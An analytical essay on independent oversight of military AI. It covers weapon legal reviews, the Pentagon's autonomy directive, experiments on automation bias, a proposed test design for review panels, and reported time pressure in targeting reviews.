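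A board would naturally review an air-defence weapon's operating mode. It could ask when a crew may switch from manual to automatic fire, when they must switch back, and what they should do if they lose contact with headquarters. The crew would then apply the approved limits without calling anyone. A large raid might force them to switch to automatic fire within seconds, so the limits would have to allow for that in advance. Details of how the computer recognises a missile would help an enemy evade the weapon, and armies will resist showing them to foreigners. Reviews of new weapons face the same secrecy problem.

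Governments can also allow more time for decisions. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack. *3/6 June False Indications*, a Joint Staff talking paper (Budura 1980), records a new rule that SAC would wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data arrived. Some critics want to go further and take land-based missiles off high alert, so that a false warning could not lead to a quick launch. Either change gives the officers on duty more time to think, which matters more than adding reviewers who would have no time to assess the warning.

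### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

In all the nuclear alarms above, people decided whether to fire. Several governments have promised in national policies and joint statements to keep it that way as they adopt AI, but these give outsiders no right to check whether they do.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either statement. A month later, Congress stated in the annual defence act that, as US policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. The provision sets no penalty and creates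 no outside reviewer. It is separate from the federal policy on AI and presidential nuclear decisions that DiNapoli described.

The wording matters because the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 were errors in the information given to decision-makers. The 2022 pledge covers the step of informing them, but the American–Chinese statement mentions only the decision itself. A government could therefore comply with the statement while letting software alone judge whether an attack was under way, provided that a person then gave the order.

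The Soviet Perimeter system shows that a promise of human control might require very little of it. If contact with the leadership was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos. Those officers would have had almost nobody to consult.

A regional board could not review a missile warning before it reached a president. If AI summarises sensor data for duty officers, the board could ask in peacetime whether they still see the raw data. In 1980, seeing that data separately let duty officers reject a false attack warning. Nuclear states would call much of the answer secret, but during the Cold War Hart and Goldwater published a description of which American command posts received data directly from which sensors.

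## Reviewing a weapon before it is used

Most states already have a legal duty to examine new weapons in peacetime, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States never joined the treaty but has its own approval rules for autonomous weapons. The European Union checks the ethics of the military research it funds. A regional board could do the same kind of system review without a duty room or a twenty-minute deadline, because no commander would be waiting for an answer.

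### The duty in Article 36

The duty applies once a state starts to study or develop a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and also when it buys one. The state must decide whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that the review can lead to a ban or to conditions on use. For example, a reviewer might let a ship's gun fire automatically on the open sea but not in a busy harbour.

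Each state reviews its own weapons. Some have standing committees, while others set up a committee for one weapon or leave the work to a single defence official. Even a commander in the field may do the review with a legal adviser, though Buchan doubts that they would have the technical knowledge to judge AI. Reviewers must know all the international law that binds their state. They must also understand test results well enough to question engineers and doctors, though they need not be either themselves. This is harder with AI, because developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Reviewers must then rely more on tests, which cover only the situations that someone thought of trying.

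More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 countries known to carry out these reviews. He infers that many states probably neglect the duty, though some may review weapons without saying so, since Article 36 does not require a state to publish or even announce a review. Reviews also contain technical details that armies hide from foreigners, so outsiders usually can't tell a careful review from a perfunctory one.

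Israel and the United States review their weapons although neither has joined the protocol. The US government says it does so as a matter of policy, and denies that Article 36 has become customary law, which would bind every state. Buchan thinks a narrower duty binds both countries, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for the laws of war, and a state can hardly do that without checking its weapons. But he reads this duty as beginning only shortly before troops receive the weapon, when changing the design is likely to be expensive.

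### Software that changes, and software that only advises

Software may change within a month of its review, whereas an artillery shell is much the same ten years later. If a review takes four months and the maker updates the program every two weeks, the version the reviewers approve will be about eight updates old. Article 36 covers "new" weapons but does not define how much change makes an old weapon new. Treating every update as a new weapon would make the reviews endless, but if no update required another review, a maker could get a cautious version approved and then make it less cautious.

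Reviewers could approve a set of tests and limits, and allow any update that passes the tests and stays within the limits. Their main job would then be to design good tests, because a gap in the tests would let the same fault through in every later version.

Software that only gives advice may escape review. A state can plausibly treat a program that ranks buildings as targets as office software because it does not fire anything. But such a program can influence who dies more than a new fuse does, and the term "method of warfare" seems broad enough to include a new way of choosing targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the software-run chain from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring tools such as Maven under the rules for weapons. Someone would still have to decide where the chain ends, since it also runs through ordinary databases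 and radio links.

The Pentagon has recently been shortening reviews. Under a memo on counter-drone equipment that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, gets no extensive review (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and any refusal must go to a special task force with written reasons (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*). Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of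 recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Drones kill soldiers while a weapon awaits review, which is a reason to keep reviews short. Ten days may be plenty for a radio jammer like those already in service, but it seems very short for software that has to tell a drone from a light aircraft. The rule on refusals also gives a reviewer with doubts a reason to approve.

### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

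The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets out the American approval process in unusual detail. It replaced a 2012 version whose drafting Scharre (2023) led.

Staff begin by checking whether the directive applies. It covers weapon systems that can select targets on their own or help an operator attack them. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or any autonomous system that is not a weapon.

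They then decide whether the weapon is autonomous, meaning that once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A drone sent to hunt for any artillery in an area for an hour would therefore be autonomous. A system that finds possible targets, ranks them and suggests when to fire is still semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which ones to attack.

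Autonomous weapons need senior approval unless they fall under one of three exemptions. The first covers operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment, not people. The second covers supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles in a similar way. The third covers non-lethal devices, such as jammers, that act on equipment without physical force. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval either.

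A new air-defence system with an automatic mode like that of the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, would probably qualify for the first exemption. It would still have to pass the ordinary tests and legal review, but the senior officials would not have to examine it. The armed service developing a weapon initially decides whether it is exempt. The service must record its reasoning and can ask a Pentagon working group for advice.

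A weapon that needs senior approval must get it twice. Before formal development, it must be approved by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At each stage, the officials check the weapon against a list of criteria.

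| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Tests and training have shown that they can |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator, and its design accounts for risks to bystanders | No separate criterion |
| Failures | The design makes them unlikely and limits the harm | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in surroundings, data and use |
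| Testing | A plan exists for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | The tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct the software quickly |
| Operators | No separate criterion | They have adequate training, clear controls and a way to switch functions off |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

The central criterion, that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is also the vaguest. According to a 2018 American government paper, the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. Under this standard, a person need not approve each attack. A commander who understands the weapon and decides where and when to release it may be exercising enough judgement, even though AI alone decides every attack that follows.

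In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the whole procedure. The directive sets no time limit for a waiver. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of each waiver, which gives some people outside the department a chance to object.

Nobody outside the government takes part in the reviews. Even the working group that supports the senior officials includes only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces. Results are hard to find. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. When the organisation's staff and others asked about this at a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The Pentagon may have had few weapons that needed approval, given the exemptions, or it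 may have kept the reviews secret.

### Is the directive still in force?

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a memo calling for an "AI-first" force. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement.

Later events suggest that the directive survived. In June a Pentagon official cited it as existing policy in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV, also described the directive's reviews as a current requirement. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, which he would have had little reason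 to do if it no longer applied. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives a more cautious account of Hegseth's January instructions, saying they implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon had still not published a new version late that month, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, summarising The Washington Post. Nothing made public since then shows that the 2023 text has been replaced, so it appears to be still in force in December 2026. A secret revision is possible, but the law requires the Pentagon to explain any change to the defence committees in Congress within 30 days.

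The directive allows weapons to select and attack targets without further human action if they are exempt or have the necessary approvals. It therefore does not require a human operator to be "in the loop", although the official who spoke to NOTUS also said that one always has been under the directive.

The next version may require less. In a letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it cut testing time or operators' room for judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to write human judgement into law. The Senate's defence bill, as it stood in June, would have barred the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but did not define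 those levels either.

Trump's memorandum requires the update to respect the chain of command, so a veto for foreign experts is very unlikely. American diplomats have also resisted weaker international rules. According to Segye Ilbo, they and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards, including human review of targets chosen by AI, from a draft text at the UN talks in Geneva in September.

### Independent experts and European money

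The European Defence Fund, through which the EU pays for joint military research and development, is the closest regional example of outside experts reviewing weapons. Under the 2021 regulation that created the fund, applicants first assess the ethics of their own project. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then screens the proposal with the help of independent experts, including specialists in defence ethics. If a project raises serious concerns, the Commission and the experts assess it in more depth. The Commission can write conditions into the funding agreement or withhold the money.

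The regulation also bars the fund from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over the choice of targets and the decision to attack when they strike people. The fund can still pay for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. Under this wording, a weapon with a human-control mode that troops can switch off might still qualify for funding, and it is unclear whether a strike on a tank counts as a strike on the crew inside.

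Like the proposed board, these reviewers are independent experts from many states in one region, but their power is much narrower. They advise the Commission, which makes the decision, and they judge a plan for a weapon before anyone has built it. A member state that rejects their view can develop the weapon with its own money, and the reviewers have no say over how its army uses it.

Still, the fund largely avoids the problem of consent that kept the Fact-Finding Commission idle for decades. Companies accept review because they want the money, and they have to show reviewers only a proposal, not a target list. A regional board that controlled a research budget or a shared testing range could use the same incentive with smaller states. It would have little influence over the United States or Russia, which can pay for their own weapons.

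### A tool that passes review and then goes to war

Suppose reviewers examine a program that recommends targets. In their trials it makes 40 recommendations a day, and ten analysts, each working eight hours, check them. That allows two hours of work per target. The reviewers approve the program. A year later a war begins and the program makes 1,000 recommendations in a day, roughly the number of targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The same ten analysts now have just under five minutes for each.

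The number of wrong targets they approve in a day is

wrong approvals = N × e × m

where N is the number of recommendations, e is the share that are wrong, and m is the share of wrong ones that the analysts miss. Take e as 5% in both periods. If the analysts miss one error in ten when they have two hours, they approve a wrong target about once every five days (40 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.2 a day). If they miss six in ten when they have five minutes, they approve 30 a day. The figures are invented, but they show how a 25-fold increase in volume can produce 150 times as many wrong approvals without any change to the software.

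Directive 3000.09 would probably not have required a senior review here. If the program only gives advice, it may not count as a weapon. If it is part of a weapon, that weapon is semi-autonomous because people select the targets, so it needs no senior approval. Even an autonomous weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The volume of use is not on that list. Arguably, 1,000 targets a day is a different mission from 40, but the armed service that wants to use the program would be the first to judge that.

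Monitoring after approval might catch it, since the criteria for fielding include watching for changes in use, but the Pentagon's record on monitoring is poor. For a report published in October 2026, GAO surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and the answers may improve because some projects were at an early stage. But the office that promotes the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to UA.News' *GAO* (2026).

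Reviewers could deal with volume by approving the program only under set working conditions. They might require an analyst to spend at least 30 minutes on each recommendation, which would limit ten analysts to 160 a day. If the logs showed a faster pace, the approval would lapse until the commander added staff or the reviewers agreed to a new limit. Article 36 already allows such conditions. Commanders would object that a fixed limit could prevent strikes on enemy missile launchers on the day they are most dangerous, so the rule might need an exception for targets that are about to fire. A minimum review time also cannot guarantee that analysts use the time well.

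Enforcing the limit is harder because, under Article 36 and the American directive, the state that wants to exceed it also decides whether to respect it. An outside board would again need automatic access to the logs, which would reveal how many targets a state at war was preparing.

Testing at a realistic pace would require less trust. Before approving the program, reviewers could give the analysts 1,000 recommendations in a day, include some they knew were wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones the analysts approved. If the targets were old or invented, foreign experts could design the exercise without seeing current plans.

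## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Researchers have run small tests in which cadets, students and doctors reviewed a machine's recommendations with errors hidden among them. Reviewers can accept a wrong recommendation out of automation bias, or reject a right one, which psychologists call algorithm aversion when it comes from distrust of the machine. An experiment needs to measure both failures, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error but also reject every correct recommendation.

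### Cadets identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadet then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

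The main analysis covers the easier pictures, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of trials, compared with 18% for university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. The paper also gives figures of 3.9% and 9%, which are lower because they are shares of all the AI trials, including those with correct advice.

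It is harder to tell how often the cadets overruled a correct machine. The paper reports algorithm aversion in 44% of trials, but this seems to count every trial in which a cadet kept their first answer after correct advice, even when the advice matched that answer. About half the recommendations were correct, and cadets had scored 77% in practice, so they probably already agreed with the machine in many of those trials.

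Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and its practice score was only 52%, barely better than guessing. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, which suggests that they paid attention to evidence of reliability.

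The public sample came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The West Point study supports this only in part. Cadets knew more about AI than the public and made fewer errors, but in the combined sample AI knowledge did not predict who would follow wrong advice. A short course on AI may therefore help board members less than practising the task itself.

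### Soldiers deciding on strikes

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting program. They used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the program, especially when expected civilian harm was high. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

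This is the largest experiment with serving personnel and a realistic display, and it is evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. But it measured how willing people are to approve recommendations, not whether they can tell sound ones from mistaken ones. Someone who distrusts a program in general may still approve a bad recommendation.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imagined choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. Thirty changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and 28 of those changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians. The robot and the human had almost the same influence. The choice had no correct answer. Every cadet received advice,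 so some may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. Still, a board weighing proportionality should probably hear the competing arguments together, as the researchers recommend, so that the last one does not have extra influence.

In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran simulated battlefield scenes for *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Participants decided whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where people relied on what they could see for themselves.

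### When people cannot check

Participants deferred far more in the two simulated drone-strike experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The first had 135 participants in a laboratory and the second had 423 online. In each trial, they saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall how it had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

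When the robot disagreed, which it did at random, people changed their answer in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. People were somewhat more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, so they were still thinking.

The participants had no military expertise, and the task did not resemble real targeting. They could check the robot's answer only against a faint memory. Those who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. The West Point cadets also answered before hearing any advice, but the features they had seen were enough to determine the correct answer. Asking people to commit to an answer first probably protects them from a machine's mistakes mainly when they have good grounds for that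 answer.

### Doctors with references and more time

Medical trials are closer to the work of a board, because the participants are qualified and have minutes to consider each case. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output. They could consult conventional references and recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

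Those doctors scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only three of their six cases contained errors, so the average understates the harm. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. Nobody had to use the machine, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. These doctors did worse despite having training, references and twelve minutes a case.

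The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more dramatic result, which Dratsch and colleagues obtained with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI product was suggesting a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
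|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the share of correct ratings when the machine was wrong, yet even the experts missed more than half.

Specialists sometimes catch most errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists supervised a language model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant invented facts in 6.5% of its answers and usually identified such inventions. But the 6.5% is their own count, so it leaves out any errors they missed. They also described many of the inventions as mild, and a claim about a test result that is missing from the file is fairly easy to check.

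### When overruling the machine makes things worse

A board can also do harm by rejecting correct recommendations, which in war may leave an enemy launcher free to fire. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies that compared people, machines and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than people alone when they outperformed the machine, but worse than the machine alone when the machine outperformed them.

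*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same team, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI. The team used AI agents to find and code 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and results varied widely between experiments. Even so, the main finding of 2024 has held up with newer systems.

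*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which fifty doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have passed over much of what it got right.

This is an argument for dividing a board's work between software and experts. AutoAnalysis found better results in experiments where people and machines handled different parts of a task, although it cannot show that the division caused those results. Software may well be better at noticing that a roof has changed between two satellite images, so experts from the region could spend their time finding out what the building is now used for.

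### What makes people better or worse at it

Expertise in the subject helps more consistently than general training in AI, as the radiologists' results suggest. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors relied less on wrong suggestions than people recruited online did. But their advantage was not significant when the software gave only written reasoning with its suggestion, possibly because fluent reasoning can persuade experts too.

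Explanations have had mixed effects. AutoAnalysis associates explanations with larger gains over people working alone. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants overrode 35% of wrong recommendations overall but only 29% when the program added a predicted outcome. A 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, concludes that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. An explanation is therefore most useful to a board if it points to something members can check, such as a dated photograph.

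People may catch more of a machine's mistakes when they discuss each case with it than when they only read its explanations. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), people who discussed each case with a program step by step had an over-reliance score of 0.47, compared with 0.65 for those who only received explanations. However, the program was right only half the time, so almost anything that made people rely on it less was likely to help. The researchers warn that the benefit may not carry over to an accurate system.

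A warning from a separate source also helped in a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors worked on six cases, three of them with planted errors in the machine's advice. Half the doctors also saw the machine's general accuracy record and, for each case, a coloured light based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped, and the three models could all miss the same error.

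Greater accuracy can make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed more errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate targeting program would make fewer mistakes, but a board might catch a smaller share of them.

The evidence that haste makes people miss a machine's mistakes is weaker than one might expect. In the aircraft experiment, people had less time for the harder pictures, which also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of visibility. Press reports about Lavender, an Israeli program for identifying suspected fighters, described operators approving its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of this kind were probably mistaken and that the level of confidence commanders would accept mattered more.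 The doctors' results suggest that more time helps little unless people use it to look for evidence against the recommendation.

There is even less evidence on accountability. The cadets earned a small course credit for finishing the survey, regardless of their score. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. If a strike goes ahead unless the board objects, members may find it more comfortable to stay silent. Requiring a signed yes or no would remove that option, but its effect on accuracy has not been tested.

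### Do groups do better?

Most of these experiments tested individuals, whereas a board deliberates as a group. The closest field evidence comes from an experiment in child protection, where teams used an algorithm when deciding on cases. *Better Together?* (2025), which reports the experiment, suggests that discussion may have contributed to the tool's success. It also cites earlier work in which groups supported by AI made better and fairer decisions than individuals, but the researchers could not compare teams with individuals directly in their own experiment.

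A different work with the same main title, *Better Together?* (2024), shows how discussion can lead people to drop their objections. Small groups debated whether a public body should adopt an AI system. In one group, made up of volunteers from the same organisation, a member remarked that AI was inevitable. Another member then gave up an objection for the sake of harmony, a third followed, and the group approved the system. The researchers think assigning someone to argue the other side might have helped. Members of a regional board could face the same pressure if they know each other well or come from allied governments.

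*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports results from routine breast screening in Germany. Software marked about 155,000 of 260,739 examinations as normal, but radiologists sent 8,032 of these to a consensus group. That led to 1,905 recalls for further tests and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about 95 recalls per cancer. The software also warned radiologists about 2,233 examinations they had been ready to pass. They accepted 1,077 of the warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

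The group therefore caught real mistakes by the machine but raised many false alarms, while the machine's warnings caught about ten times as many mistakes by people. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, since the software gave no "normal" label to two-fifths of the examinations, presumably including the most doubtful ones. Still, the result suggests that a board should expect to find few errors among the cases a good program marks as clear.

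### Hours of work and separate sources

None of these experiments gave independent experts several hours, a telephone and sources the machine had never used. In the model of the Minab errors, they mostly help to estimate m, the chance that a reviewer misses an error visible in the file, and help little with q, the share of errors that the file does not reveal. The doctors were closest to a board's position because they had reference books, but they could not learn from a reference book that a patient's record belonged to someone else.

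Outside sources should help a board, since people defer less to a machine when they can verify its answer. How much they would help is unknown. Members might search only for facts that support the machine's recommendation, or stop at the first map consistent with it.

Some failures would escape even a careful check of each recommendation. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026), classic automation bias leaves the alternatives in view, whereas software that sorts and filters information can remove them before a commander knows there was a choice. A board that reviews only the strikes a machine proposes would never learn that the machine had filtered out a safer option. The experiments also cannot measure the value of independence, because no participant faced a commander or government that wanted a particular answer.

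### Testing a board directly

In a direct test, the organisers would take several hundred old or invented target files for which they know the correct answers, and plant errors in some of them. Half the errors would be detectable from the file itself, for example from a playground in a dated image, and half only from outside sources, such as a school's website. Invented places would need invented websites and witnesses whom the panels could telephone.

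The organisers would randomly assign the files to panels of five. Blind panels would judge a file before seeing the machine's recommendation, and informed panels would see it from the start. Each file would go to both kinds of panel, so that differences in difficulty would not skew the comparison. Half the panels of each kind could use only the file, and half could search outside it. Single officers with the same access would also review the files, to show whether five people are worth the extra cost. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) provides a method for comparing people alone, people with AI and AI alone when advice is assigned at random. In its trial, an algorithm's risk scores did not make a judge's bail decisions more accurate.

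Three measurements matter:

- catch rate = faulty files stopped ÷ all faulty files
- wrongful veto rate = sound files stopped ÷ all sound files
- working time for each file, in minutes and in person-hours

A panel that rejected recommendations at random would reject the same share of wrong ones as right ones, so the difference between the two shares shows how well a panel tells them apart. In the 2022 study of predicted outcomes, participants overrode 35% of wrong recommendations and failed to adopt 18% of right ones, a difference of only 17 percentage points. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, reviewers with those rates would catch about 18 of the wrong ones and reject about 175 of the right ones.

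The share of faulty files in a test should be chosen carefully, because it can affect how readily reviewers flag a file. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared how radiologists read the same 758 examinations in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and in a test set where half the women had it. Without AI, they flagged 34% of the examinations in ordinary screening and 59% in the test. They found more of the cancers in the test, but false alarms among healthy women rose from 4% to 33%. Panels that expected errors in half their files would probably become just as suspicious, and the test would overstate how many errors they would catch and how many decisions they would veto in real use.

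The test takes a long time at realistic error rates. To distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 75% by the usual statistical standards, each kind of panel would need to review about 55 faulty files. If one file in ten is faulty, that means 550 files, or 183 hours of review at 20 minutes a file. Ten panels of the same kind could split the files and finish in about 18 hours each. Distinguishing 50% from 65% would take roughly three times as long. Both estimates are somewhat low, because decisions by the same panel tend to be similar.

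The people who score the results should not know which panel produced them. The protocol for the trial in Pakistan, *Trust or Verify?*, includes the same precaution. Some panels should get several hours for each file, since 20 minutes may be too short to reach someone in a town by telephone if nobody answers at first.

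## How many decisions a board could review, and how fast

Testing panels on old files would show how well they judge a case, but not how many cases a board could handle in a war. That depends on how many reviewers the board has, how long each case takes and how unevenly the cases arrive. The time spent per case varies widely in existing practice. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person a program had marked as a fighter, while British judges can spend almost an hour on a surveillance warrant.

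### Twenty seconds a name in Gaza

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a program called Lavender. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. At one point the list of people with high scores held as many as 37,000 names, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the account.

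Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for a score, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. One of the article's sources spent about 20 seconds on each name, just to make sure it belonged to a man, although officers knew that about 10% of the identifications were errors. This check could not catch a man who had never fought. If the 10% applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly.

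The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to The Guardian, calling Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denying that it uses AI to identify terrorists. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that staff assess the expected civilian harm for every strike. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, since the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale, as the legal commentary *Expedient or Reckless* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes. It is also possible that the directives say what the army claims and that some officers ignored them.

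Outsiders cannot establish how long officers spent on each name without access to the army's systems, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out. Kahn and colleagues doubted the early reports of 20-second checks. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the army uses in Gaza and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. That criticism would hold however long the checks took.

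If the testimony is right, a lack of time does not fully explain why the checks were so short. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name said he did dozens a day, according to Common Dreams. At that pace, 60 checks take 20 minutes. He could have spent five minutes on each and finished in five hours, unless other duties filled his day. The officers told +972 that most people on the list were too unimportant to deserve more time. Extra reviewers would not have changed that view, though a rule setting a minimum time might have made the checks longer.

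### Up to an hour for a British warrant

In Britain, ministers and some senior police officers issue warrants to intercept messages or hack into devices, but a judge must normally approve each warrant before it takes effect. The judges work part-time for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which is independent of the agencies that apply for warrants. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records that in October 2024 IPCO went from 15 judges working 90 days a year to 13 working 80.

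The types of application that the judges could refuse add up to about 7,200 for 2024. The judges refused 13, or roughly one in 550. They also asked for more information in 93 cases, most of which were approved after the applicant supplied it or revised the application. The low refusal rate could mean that agencies prepare their applications carefully because they expect a judge to read them, or that the judges are lenient. The report gives no count of bad applications that were approved, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

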